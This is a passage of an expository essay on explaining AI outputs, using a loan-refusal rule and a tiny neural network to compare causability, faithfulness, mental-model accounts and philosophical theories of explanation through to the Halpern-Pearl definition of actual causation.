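# Explaining AI outputs: causal explanation and users' mental models

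## What it means to explain an AI output

Explaining an AI output means saying why a system produced a particular result, such as turning down a loan application or marking a tissue sample as a tumour. The problem is about as old as AI itself. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections, worked by logical inference on symbols that a person could read. It could therefore print a trace of its steps, which was the basis for explaining its advice. The neural networks inside most current systems leave no such readable trace, which is largely why the research field of explainable AI exists.

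Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, use MYCIN as their example of the transparency of older systems. They define explaining, which newer systems lack, as providing the causes of observed phenomena in a comprehensible manner, by describing their logical and causal relationships in language.

Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone who has an income below 40,000 or a default (a debt the person failed to repay) on record. It refuses an applicant who has an income of 35,000 and a default. The refusal is the output, and the applicant is the user. "User" here means anyone who receives an explanation, so the lender's clerk and engineers can be users too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) defines two terms that writers on the subject borrow from philosophy. The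 explanandum is what needs explaining, here the refusal, and the explanans is whatever the lender offers to explain it.

The whole program fits into one equation:

refused = (income below 40,000) OR (default on record)

Variables with equations of this sort make up a causal model. We can use the model to work out the effect of an intervention, which means setting one variable by hand and leaving the other equations alone. If we set the applicant's income to 45,000, the program still refuses her because of the default. If we remove the default but leave her income at 35,000, it also refuses her, so she gets the loan only if both change.

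### Causes, comprehension and words

Suppose the bank sends her the program's source code. The code contains every cause of the refusal, but she learns nothing from it if she cannot read code. A similar problem arose in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. Another Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the company had to do in practice. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, communicating an algorithm is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit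 Scores*, a commentary on the case, the judges also considered a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure insufficient. They suggested telling people how far different data would have led to a different result.

An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong, which is harder to notice. The bank tells the applicant that it refused her because her employment history is unstable. She understands the letter, but it is wrong because the program never looks at employment. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this case as its example of an unfaithful explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) calls an explanation plausible if its audience finds it understandable, intuitive and convincing. The applicant would need some access to the program to find out whether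 a plausible letter is also faithful.

The requirement for words looks like the weakest of the three. The bank could show the applicant a chart with her income under a line at 40,000 and a red mark beside her default, and she would probably understand without a sentence of text. Similarly, *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) recommends that programs that count stained tumour cells mark each counted cell on the image, so that the pathologist can check and correct the count. Holzinger and his co-authors list images, as well as text, among the things people understand directly, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires language.

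Still, the requirement may be useful, because pictures are good at showing where something is but poor at showing how two things combine. The applicant cannot tell from the chart with the line and the red mark whether the program refuses people for either fault or only for both. The problem is worse with heat maps, which are coloured overlays that estimate how much each part of an image mattered to an output. Plass and colleagues point out that different techniques often give different maps for the same image, and that a viewer from outside the field usually does not know which technique made the map or where it fails.

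### Explainability and causability

The 2019 paper is better known for a distinction than for its definition of explaining. Explainability, as Holzinger and colleagues use the word, belongs to a system. It consists in highlighting the parts of the machine's representations and of its model that contributed to a particular prediction, or to the model's accuracy in training, and it involves no reference to how any human thinks. Causability is their own coinage, on the pattern of "usability". It is the extent to which an explanation brings a human expert to a specified level of causal understanding, and does so effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction, in a specified context of use. Effectiveness here concerns the right level of detail, and efficiency the time and effort it takes. (The group later turned the idea into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale.)

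Explainability and causability can differ widely, as the lender's program shows. The program is about as explainable as a program can be, since its rule is one line long and anyone with access can point to the clause that triggered the refusal. Its causability depends on who is reading. The engineer who maintains the program understands the refusal from the code at once, but the applicant reading the same printout does not. The paper that defines causability calls it a property of a person, but the definition seems to make it a relation between an explanation, a reader and an occasion.

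Causability is hard to measure because human and machine models of the same facts often differ. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) gives the two models separate symbols. Ideally they would coincide, but in practice human models often rest on causal mechanisms, while machine models rest mostly on correlation. Measuring the causability of a machine's explanation therefore requires either a causal model or a mapping from one model to the other. For the loan rule the mapping is trivial, because "income" means the same in the program as it does to the applicant, but nobody has such a mapping for most trained systems.

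The paper also limits "explanation" to what peers give each other, as physicians do in medical reports. It excludes the explanations teachers give students and scientific explanation in the strict sense, about which philosophers have several competing theories.

Their main illustration shows how much this matters. They asked an experienced pathologist to say what he had considered relevant in diagnosing a case of alcoholic steatohepatitis, a fatty inflammation of the liver. He gave a dozen findings, among them fatty degeneration in an estimated 30% of the tissue and ballooned liver cells, most of them surrounded by a type of white blood cell. The list is all observation, with hardly a "because" in it. A colleague can supply the missing links, because training has given both of them much the same causal picture of liver disease. A patient would get very little from it. So when Rueda, Delgado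 Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, adopt the definition in an argument about explanations that doctors owe to patients, they are asking more of it than its authors did: the listener no longer brings half of the explanation along. (Nor does the expert always have his own half. Holzinger's group concede that specialists are sometimes unable to explain their decisions.)

### Written rules and trained networks

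Unlike the lender's rule, the rules of a neural network are not written by anyone. Its designers set up layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. At first the weights are arbitrary and the outputs useless. A training procedure then runs the network on examples with known answers, compares its outputs with those answers, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the difference.

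If the lender trained such a network on its past decisions, the network might refuse the same applicant, and quite possibly everyone else whom the written rule refuses. But an engineer who opened it up would not find the figure 40,000 anywhere. The network's equivalent of that threshold would be spread over its weights, of which a large network has millions. People call such a system a black box because, although the engineer can inspect every weight, a person can't follow how the weights together produce a decision.

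The usual remedy is a second program that explains the first one's output after the fact. One common type of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share of responsibility for the output, for instance so much to income and so much to the default. Another is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. Both usually show how outputs depend on inputs without examining the inside of the network.

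A network learns correlations in training, and some of them are accidental. Plass and colleagues mention a program for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, whose predictions turned out to be associated with the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. If the ink changed the prediction, it was a cause of the output, even though it doesn't cause melanoma.

A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text that produces text of its own, piece by piece. It is no easier to interpret than other neural networks. *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, divides the field into work on the model's inner mechanisms and work on the individual outputs it gives for particular tasks. Unlike other networks, a language model can give a fluent reply, called a self-explanation, when a user asks why it gave an answer. A reasoning model also writes out step-by-step text before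 it answers, called its reasoning text or chain of thought. This text resembles MYCIN's trace, but MYCIN's trace recorded the inferences that produced the advice, and nobody can assume the same of text that a network has generated. Language models easily produce explanations that people can understand, but whether those explanations give the actual causes of an output needs to be checked.

### The rival account

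The bank could instead tell the refused applicant that it turned her down because her income is below 40,000. That is true and plainly worded, and a low income is enough by itself for a refusal, so on a fair reading the letter meets all three of Holzinger's demands. But if she applies again a year later, when she earns 45,000, the program will still refuse her because of the default that the letter left out.

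The preprint of *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a worse version of this example. The lender tells a woman that she would have got the credit with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that the system would also have approved her if she had been a man.

In both cases, the error was in the applicant's mental model, her internal representation of how the system works, which she uses to predict what it will do. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets a person interpret and predict a system, simulate it mentally, and know its limits. The rival to the causal definition is therefore that an explanation is whatever gives the user an accurate mental model of the system. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) contains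 a mild version of this idea, in which explanation is a way to help users build a more accurate model.

Other researchers who start from the user's mental model do not require accuracy. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) hold that an explanation succeeds when the recipient's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. They think faithfulness helps with this but is not strictly necessary. The applicant's second refusal does contradict her model, but they would not call that a failure, because she revises her idea of the program and tests it again, and they count the whole process as the explanation. Martens and colleagues instead ask for a good fit between the explanation and the recipient's mental model. That standard is risky on its own because an explanation can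 fit a mistaken model well, and they warn in their preprint of doctors who follow flawed advice because the explanation does not contradict what they already think.

Calling a mental model accurate requires saying what it is accurate about. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, applies to language models an older distinction between functional mental models, which represent how a person could use a system, and structural ones, which describe how it works. The applicant might have an excellent functional model and no structural model.

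Holzinger's group would accept a good part of this, since causability already measures what a person has understood, but they would disagree about whether an explanation has to give causes. Suppose the bank let the applicant try out fifty imaginary applications, and she could then predict every decision. The bank would have explained its program to her under the rival account, but not under the 2019 definition, because nobody gave her any causes, in words or otherwise. Which account is better depends on what people want explanations for and on how explanations affect their recipients' beliefs, which researchers can test.

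Even if we choose the mental-model account of explanation, we still have to decide what can count as a cause of an output, because a structural model of the lender's program represents what causes what inside it. The most natural test for a cause is whether the output would have been different without it. Strangely, neither the applicant's low income nor her default counts as a cause by this test, because the program would still have refused her if only one of them were removed. She may also have had another sort of cause in mind when she asked. As Martens and colleagues observe, why the system denied her credit is a different question from why she is not creditworthy, and a program can predict defaults well from proxy variables without containing an answer to the second.

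## Theories of explanation and what each would accept

Holzinger's group left scientific explanation out of their definition, although philosophers of science have probably worked harder than anyone on what an explanation is. They have produced several theories, which differ on what the bank would have to tell the refused applicant.

### Deduction from laws

The modern debate began when Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, asked why the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands much more than the glass. Some statements in this account describe the particular case: the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct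 heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

Philosophers call the general pattern the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "to do with laws"):

C1, C2, ..., Ck (particular conditions)
L1, L2, ..., Lr (general laws)
therefore E (a description of what happened)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of what is being explained must follow logically from the stated conditions and laws, the deduction must need at least one of the laws, the conditions and laws must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must all be true. An explanation that meets all four could have served as a prediction if someone had put it together before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore count "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" as incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from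 that information alone.

The lender's written rule fits the pattern. The program refuses everyone with an income below 40,000, the applicant's income is 35,000, and so it refuses her. If we assume for now that a program's rule can count as a law, this explanation is complete. The letter gave her this same explanation, which left out her default and misled her about her chances a year later. The deductive model gives no reason to object to the letter, because the refusal follows from her income alone.

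Now suppose the bank replaces the rule with a tiny neural network. The network receives the applicant's income in tens of thousands, x, and a number d, which is 1 for someone with a default on record and 0 for everyone else. Two units in the middle layer compute

h1 = max(0, 1.2 − 0.3x)
h2 = max(0, 0.8d − 0.1)

and a final unit computes the score s = 2 × h1 + h2. The bank refuses anyone whose score is above 0. For the applicant x is 3.5 and d is 1, so h1 is 0.15, h2 is 0.7 and her score is 1.0. The network makes the same decisions as the written rule, but the figure 40,000 no longer appears in it. (It survives only as the ratio of 1.2 to 0.3, which is 4.)

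The arithmetic is a valid deduction of the refusal from a list of weights and two facts about the applicant. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a network of any size can be explained this way. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It was trained on 41,479 mammograms, and in clinical use its four-way classifications matched expert assessments 90% of the time. Their explanation of why the network put an image in a certain class would list the weights of every node, the connections, the layout of the network and the numbers that encode the image. The classification can be deduced from these facts and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class.

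This explanation has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required, but it would give a patient millions of numbers. She could not tell from them whether the network had responded to the tissue or to a mark in the corner of the scan.

### The flagpole and the score

The classic objection to the deductive model is that it ignores the direction of causes. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, summarise it with a flagpole. We can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and trigonometry. We can equally deduce the height from the shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) recounts an older version from Aristotle, who contrasted two valid arguments about the planets. The first deduces that the planets are near from the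 fact that they do not twinkle. The second deduces that they do not twinkle from the fact that they are near, and only this one explains its conclusion.

The small network has the same problem. Given the weights, the default and a score of 1.0, we can work backwards to find that h2 is 0.7, so h1 must be 0.15, so x must be 3.5. We have deduced the applicant's salary of 35,000 from her score, but it would be absurd to say that the score explains her salary.

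The model also allows irrelevant facts. Erasmus and colleagues mention an old example in which someone casts a spell on salt, puts it in water and explains that it dissolved because hexed salt dissolves. They think irrelevant additions make a deductive explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation. For AI this is a serious weakness, because users usually ask for an explanation to find out which facts were relevant. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that its program refuses everyone who has a low income and owns a bicycle, and she might sell her bicycle, wrongly thinking it had counted against her.

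Hempel later added a version for statistical laws. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of explaining a patient's breast cancer by her mutated BRCA1 gene, which makes the disease more likely. This version doesn't help much with a single classification, because a trained classifier normally gives the same result for the same input. Erasmus and colleagues therefore use it to explain the network's accuracy instead, citing the training procedure and the data. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), objects that this no longer explains any particular output. Knowing that a network is usually right about cats, for example, does not explain why it classified a particular picture as a cat.

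Statistical explanation would suit chatbots better, since they commonly choose each next piece of text at random, using probabilities computed by the network. But Hempel required the laws to make the outcome highly probable. If a chatbot picks a word that had a 2% chance, his statistical model does not explain that word, however much an engineer knows about the network.

### Following the causal process

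In a 1984 book, the philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to make causes central to explanation again. On his view, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of processes and the places where they meet. A process is causal if it can carry a mark along with it. A scratch made on a moving car is still there a mile later. The car's shadow may change shape as it crosses a wall, but it doesn't keep that change afterwards, so a moving shadow is not a causal process. Two causal processes interact when they meet and change each other, as colliding particles do. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of noise-cancelling headphones, in which a sound wave meets its mirror image and the result is silence.

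This handles the flagpole well, because light travels past the pole to the ground and nothing travels from the shadow to the pole. How it applies to a neural network is less clear. Erasmus and colleagues describe the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. Páez replies that this is only an analogy, because the signals between nodes are numbers, which have no energy or momentum to transmit.

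The electrical processes in the computer are real causal processes. But an account of the currents in a chip would help the applicant even less than the list of weights, and it would do little for the engineer either, because it would not show which currents had to do with income. Páez adds, following the philosopher Juan Durán, that each run of a program may use different physical parts of the machine. Two identical refusals could therefore have different explanations of Salmon's kind.

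The new mechanists, a later group of philosophers, allow more freedom in the choice of level. They explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it and what those parts do, as a biology textbook explains how a cell makes protein. A mechanistic explanation stops at whatever level the discipline treats as basic. Biologists do not go down to quarks, and Erasmus and colleagues think an explanation of a network can likewise stop at nodes and layers. Páez rejects this too, because the new mechanists define parts and activities by their physical properties. The approach is nevertheless popular among people who study the internal workings of networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as understanding networks through causal explanations, and argue that networks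 contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's theory, interventionism, does not rely on laws or energy. On this view, we explain an event by showing what it depends on, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different. The dependence has to hold under interventions, which Woodward defines by four conditions. Buijsman (2026) quotes them in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, and we can apply them to a bank employee who types a new income into the applicant's file.

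First, the typing must change the income figure. Second, it must override everything else that normally fixes the figure, so that her payslip no longer affects it. Third, the typing may affect the decision only through the income figure, so the employee must not delete the default at the same time. Fourth, the typing must be statistically independent of other causes of the decision. If the employee raised incomes only for people with clean records, we would wrongly attribute the effect of the clean record to income.

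The flagpole is no longer a problem. Cutting a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole. Similarly, changing the applicant's income changes her score, but overwriting the score in the computer's memory doesn't change her income.

Interventions on the small network give the following results.

| Income | Default on record | Score | Decision |
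|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | yes | 1.0 | refused |
| 45,000 | yes | 0.7 | refused |
| 35,000 | no | 0.3 | refused |
| 45,000 | no | 0 | approved |

The applicant could understand this table without knowing any of the weights, and it would have spared her the second application. Its second row also shows what was wrong with the letter that mentioned only her income. Interventionism therefore gives us grounds to criticise a letter that satisfies the deductive model.

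A counterfactual explanation gives the user one row of such a table. Páez thinks this tells people how to change an output but not why it changes, and he quotes an earlier paper by Buijsman, who says a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. The fourth row seems to support them, because an applicant who saw only that row would learn that the two changes together are enough, but not that both are necessary.

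Interventionism does not rule out the list of weights, though. Anyone who has the weights can in principle compute the answer to every what-if question about the inputs, so the list is the best explanation available if we judge explanations by how many such questions they answer. It fails the applicant only because she cannot do the computation, so we can rule it out only by taking account of the person who asks.

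### Whether the dependence is causal

Woodward's theory was originally about causes, and it is not obvious that an income of 35,000 causes a neural network to do anything. A network is a mathematical function, and we would not normally say that the number 3.5 causes 1.2 − 0.3 × 3.5 to equal 0.15.

Buijsman concludes that, strictly speaking, machine learning systems contain no causes. He argues first that researchers define and analyse these systems as functions that approximate data, and that people who ask for an explanation want to know about the function, regardless of which chip computes it. Second, he argues that the systems are software, which several recent philosophical accounts describe as an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. Because we use the specification to judge whether a machine has made a mistake, it can't be the same thing as what any one machine does.

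The obvious reply is that a loan refusal is produced by physical events, not by an abstract object. Somebody entered the applicant's data on a particular day, and a computer then carried out a series of steps, each a physical event that caused the next.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different questions. If the applicant asks why the bank's computer refused her last Tuesday, she is asking about an event, and the answer is its cause. If she asks why the network refuses anyone with her figures, she is asking about a function, and the answer is arithmetic. The two answers normally contain the same information, because the computer did what the function prescribes, but they differ when the machine malfunctions. Suppose a man has an income of 45,000 and no default, and a memory fault turns his approval into a refusal. The arithmetic gives an approval, so only a causal account that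 includes the fault can explain his refusal.

Buijsman's view also makes less practical difference than one might expect. He finds that changes to a network's inputs or training data can still satisfy Woodward's four conditions with the word "cause" removed. His main difficulty is direction, because equations can be solved either way, as the calculation from score to income showed. Some philosophers answer that a different output could have come from many different inputs, so there is no definite fact about what the input would have been. Buijsman doesn't think this is enough, because programs that generate counterfactual explanations start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Once someone has defined "nearest", there can be a single answer.

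He relies instead on the order of execution. Any computer that runs the network must have the input before it can compute the output, and changing the output later in the run cannot alter the input. This works, but it reintroduces causes, since he says we may base the asymmetry on causation in the physical machine. For explanations of single outputs, it seems simpler to talk about causes from the start and to remember that they operate in a running program.

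Some facts about outputs have a purely mathematical explanation, and Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose that 10% of the applicants in one group would default on a loan, and 30% of those in another. A program refuses 80% of the future defaulters and 10% of the reliable payers in each group, so it treats the groups alike by both measures. But it refuses 17% of the first group overall and 31% of the second. Engineers can't equalize this third rate as well, because all three rates can match across groups only in a few special cases, such as when the groups have equal default rates.

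What-if questions about training, by contrast, have answers that engineers can act on. Buijsman mentions facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. The accuracy gap shrank considerably when developers made the data more representative.

### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen argued that explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context" (quoted in Schuster and Boge), and that philosophers had been wrong from the beginning to treat it as a relation between theory and fact alone. An explanation answers a question, and what people are asking for depends on the situation. A loan applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" may want to know why it refused her rather than approving the loan, why it refused her rather than her neighbour, or why it refused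 her this year when it accepted her last year. The alternative in such a question is called the contrast case, and people often leave it unsaid.

Peter Lipton, another philosopher, held that to answer a contrastive question, why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has nothing corresponding to it in the history of Q. Suppose a man with an income of 50,000 and a default asks why the bank refused him but approved his colleague, who has the same salary and no default. His salary is part of the history of his refusal, but his colleague earns the same, so only the default explains the difference.

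This helps considerably with neural networks. The same network assessed the man and his colleague, so its weights are not part of the answer either. The list of weights was a good explanation under the deductive model and an excellent one under interventionism, but it does not answer this man's question. Suppose instead that the bank had approved an identical application last year, then retrained the network, and he asked why it refused him this year. The weights, or more precisely the new training data, would then be the difference that explains the refusal.

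More than one explanation can satisfy Lipton's requirement. The original applicant differs from the approved colleague in both her income and her default, and either difference is enough, so the letter that mentions only her income would still pass. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the contrast case is an approval that never happened, so it has no history. We have to imagine one by asking what would have led to an approval, which takes us back to the table of interventions.

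### How people choose a cause

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought this literature to computer scientists. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, mostly on everyday explanations of particular events. He thought that researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who know a system best are poor judges of what will be useful to a lay user.

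Miller reports four main findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the other. They rarely expect a complete cause, and select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation. Explaining is also social, because the person who explains adapts the explanation to what they believe the listener believes.

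The second finding matters most for AI, since a network's output may depend on thousands of inputs. People choose which causes to mention partly by how abnormal they are. After a house fire, investigators mention the faulty wiring and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. People also tend to pick out actions that break a rule. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser showed this with a story about a university department where administrative staff may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Readers tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had.

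People are also more likely to name a cause that somebody could have controlled than one that nobody could. This seems sensible in a refusal letter, because the applicant can try to earn more or clear a debt but can't change her age.

Both habits can mislead when a bank builds them into its letters. Which fact seems abnormal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If most of the bank's applicants earn less than 40,000, an employee will see the applicant's default as unusual, while she, whose friends may all have unpaid debts, would pick her income. Selecting causes that applicants can control is more dangerous, because a program that mentions only those causes would always leave out sex discrimination, as the lender did in the example from Martens and colleagues.

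### Rules for the wording

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation assume the speaker is cooperating, and he described cooperation with four maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

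The maxims work well as a checklist for the bank. The letter that wrongly blamed an unstable employment history broke the maxim of quality. Sending the source code would break the maxims of quantity and manner. The sentence about the bicycle is true and short, but irrelevant.

Grice's most useful idea here is that listeners draw conclusions, which he called implicatures, from what a speaker leaves out. If somebody says she has read some of the report, we assume she hasn't read all of it, because otherwise she would have said so. Similarly, the applicant who read that the bank had refused her because of her income reasonably assumed there was no other reason. The letter was true, but she formed a false belief because she assumed the bank was being cooperative. A bank that wants to keep its letters short therefore has to consider what the reader will infer from what it leaves out, as well as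 whether each sentence is correct. In this case, it could add "and because of your earlier default".

An explanation can often leave things out harmlessly. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed us to say that a lump of sugar disappeared because somebody put it into hot tea, since everyone can supply the missing law. Leaving out a default in a bank's records may not be harmless, because the applicant may not know that it affects the decision.

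### Can an output be too complex to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues use the older theories to defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet by the law that magnets attract iron, or by a long list of more detailed laws about forces, friction and motion. The second explanation is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws. They argue that the same holds for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations, so a neural network is as explainable as the steel ball. On their view, the trade-off that people see between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understanding.

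On this view, explaining a network's output is easy, and the hard part is what its proponents call interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that people understand better, for example by approximating the network with a short decision tree. They accept that many bad and baffling accounts therefore count as explanations. Yunus Prasetya objected that, on Philip Kitcher's theory, explanations are valuable because they cover many phenomena with few patterns of argument, and that a long description of one network does the opposite. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) grant that such a description may unify very little, but repeat that even unimpressive explanations count as explanations.

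Páez thinks the thesis is either trivial or false, depending on what "explanation" means. If it means the causes themselves, known or unknown, the thesis is trivial, since every output has causes. If it means a true account that somebody can give, he thinks the thesis is false for deep networks. He gives several reasons, some better than others.

One argument is that the inputs pass through so many nonlinear steps that we cannot relate the weights to the original features. In a linear system we can consider each input's effect separately, but in a network the effect of one input may depend on all the others. This is true, but Erasmus and colleagues would agree, because it supports their point that the explanation is hard to understand.

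Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different sets of weights would give equally accurate predictions. This seems mistaken, because training ends with one particular set even if the data would fit others, and the bank has that set in a file. The argument holds only for people without access to the file, such as the applicant.

Páez's objection about laws is stronger. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a history of the debate, Salmon explains why Hempel and Oppenheim needed laws and not just true generalisations. Even if all the apples in Salmon's refrigerator are yellow, that does not explain the colour of any of them, and a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it in. A law does support claims about what would happen in such cases. It must also apply everywhere and, if fundamental, mention no particular objects. Páez says that a description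 of a trained network is a set of statements about the weights of one custom-made device, so it is not general. Schuster and Boge are also sceptical that a network instantiates a law.

Páez is right that no physicist would call the weights a law of nature. But a network differs from the refrigerator in the respect that matters most for explanation, because its equations support what-if statements about applicants who never existed. If someone else with an income of 30,000 had applied, the network would have refused them too. Páez himself writes earlier in the chapter that these models are akin to a law because they are abstract and have infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. His objection weakens the claim that networks fit Hempel's model, but it doesn't affect the interventionist version, which needs only a dependence that holds under changes. Páez says a counterfactual theory would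 have been the more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward aside because he asks for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they consider a matter of quality.

Much of the dispute is about what may be called an "explanation", which makes no difference to the applicant. Both sides agree that she cannot use a list of weights and want to give her something simpler. The EU's highest court reached the same conclusion in the Austrian credit case without relying on a theory of explanation.

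Páez disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues about whether a simpler account has to be true. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's observation that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself, so any simplification must be wrong somewhere. He concludes that we should drop the demand for truth, speak of understanding instead, and accept simplified models that are "true enough" if people can use them successfully. Erasmus and colleagues keep the full account as a standard that a simplification can match more or less closely.

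On this point Erasmus and colleagues have the better case, at least for anyone who has the network. A decision tree that imitates a large network will be wrong about some applicants, but the bank can identify them by running both. It can also check a single sentence in the letter before sending it. If the draft says that the applicant would get the loan with an income of 45,000, an employee can enter that figure, leave the default unchanged, and see that the network still rejects her application.

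## Which inputs caused a single output

When the employee enters an income of 45,000 and the program still refuses the applicant, he learns that her low income was not the only obstacle. He still doesn't know what caused the refusal. Computer scientists have proposed several exact definitions of a cause, and these give different answers even for a one-line rule.

### The loan rule as a causal model

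Most of the definitions use a formal version of the causal model. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values depend on factors outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the model's equations determine. A model M is a pair (S, F), where S lists the variables with their possible values and F contains one equation for each endogenous variable. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through others, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

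The loan rule needs three endogenous variables. L is 1 if the applicant's income is below 40,000, D is 1 if she has a default on record, and R is 1 if the program refuses her. Otherwise they are 0. The rule is then

R = max(L, D)

The exogenous variables are the factors that determined her income and her record, such as her job and an old unpaid bill. In her context, L and D are both 1, so R is 1.

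An intervention that sets X to x replaces the equation for X with X = x. Halpern writes [X ← x]φ for the claim that φ would hold after such an intervention. For example, [L ← 0](R = 1) is true of the applicant, because the program would refuse her even with a higher income.

### The but-for test

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In Halpern's notation, X = x is a but-for cause of φ if both are true in the actual context and setting X to some other value x′, written [X ← x′], makes φ false.

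Neither of the applicant's faults passes this test. [L ← 0] and [D ← 0] each leave R at 1, so the refusal seems to have no cause in her application.

The test works well for other applicants. The man who earns 50,000 and has a default would get the loan without the default, so it is a but-for cause. The test also works for a more lenient program that refuses only people with both faults, R = min(L, D). Under that rule, removing either of the applicant's faults would get her the loan, so each is a but-for cause. The test fails only when someone has more faults than are needed for a refusal. The result is absurd, because the man's default would stop being a cause of his refusal if his salary dropped to 35,000.

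### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea behind the but-for test but allow us to apply it under altered circumstances. If we imagine that the applicant had no default, her low income does make a difference, which shows that it mattered. It is hard to say which alterations are fair, since with enough of them almost anything could make a difference to almost anything else.

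Their definition has three conditions, and X may stand for one variable or several:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X in a suitably altered situation, as explained below.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions. Without this, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

To check AC2, we divide the endogenous variables into a set W, which we may alter, and a set Z, which contains X and everything else. We then look for values w for W and a different value x′ for X such that

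(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] makes φ false, and
(b) [X ← x, W ← w] leaves φ true, even if we also set any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test in the altered situation. Part (b) ensures that the alteration did not produce the difference by itself.

To test whether the applicant's low income was a cause, we put D in W and set it to 0. If L is also 0, R is 0, which satisfies (a). If L is 1, R is 1, which satisfies (b). Her low income is therefore a cause of the refusal, and by the same argument so is her default. In the 2005 journal version, Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match, either of which would have been enough to burn down the forest.

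The journal version made part (b) stricter because Hopkins and Pearl had found a counterexample about a prisoner and two gunmen. A loan program can have the same structure. Suppose it refuses anyone who has a default, and anyone with a low income who asks for a large loan. A man with a low income and a default asks for a small loan. His income played no part in the refusal, but the 2001 definition makes it a cause because his income would decide the outcome if he had no default and asked for a large loan. The 2005 version requires (b) to hold even if we make only some of these imagined changes. If we remove the default but keep the small loan, the program approves him despite his low income, so (b) fails and his income is not a cause.

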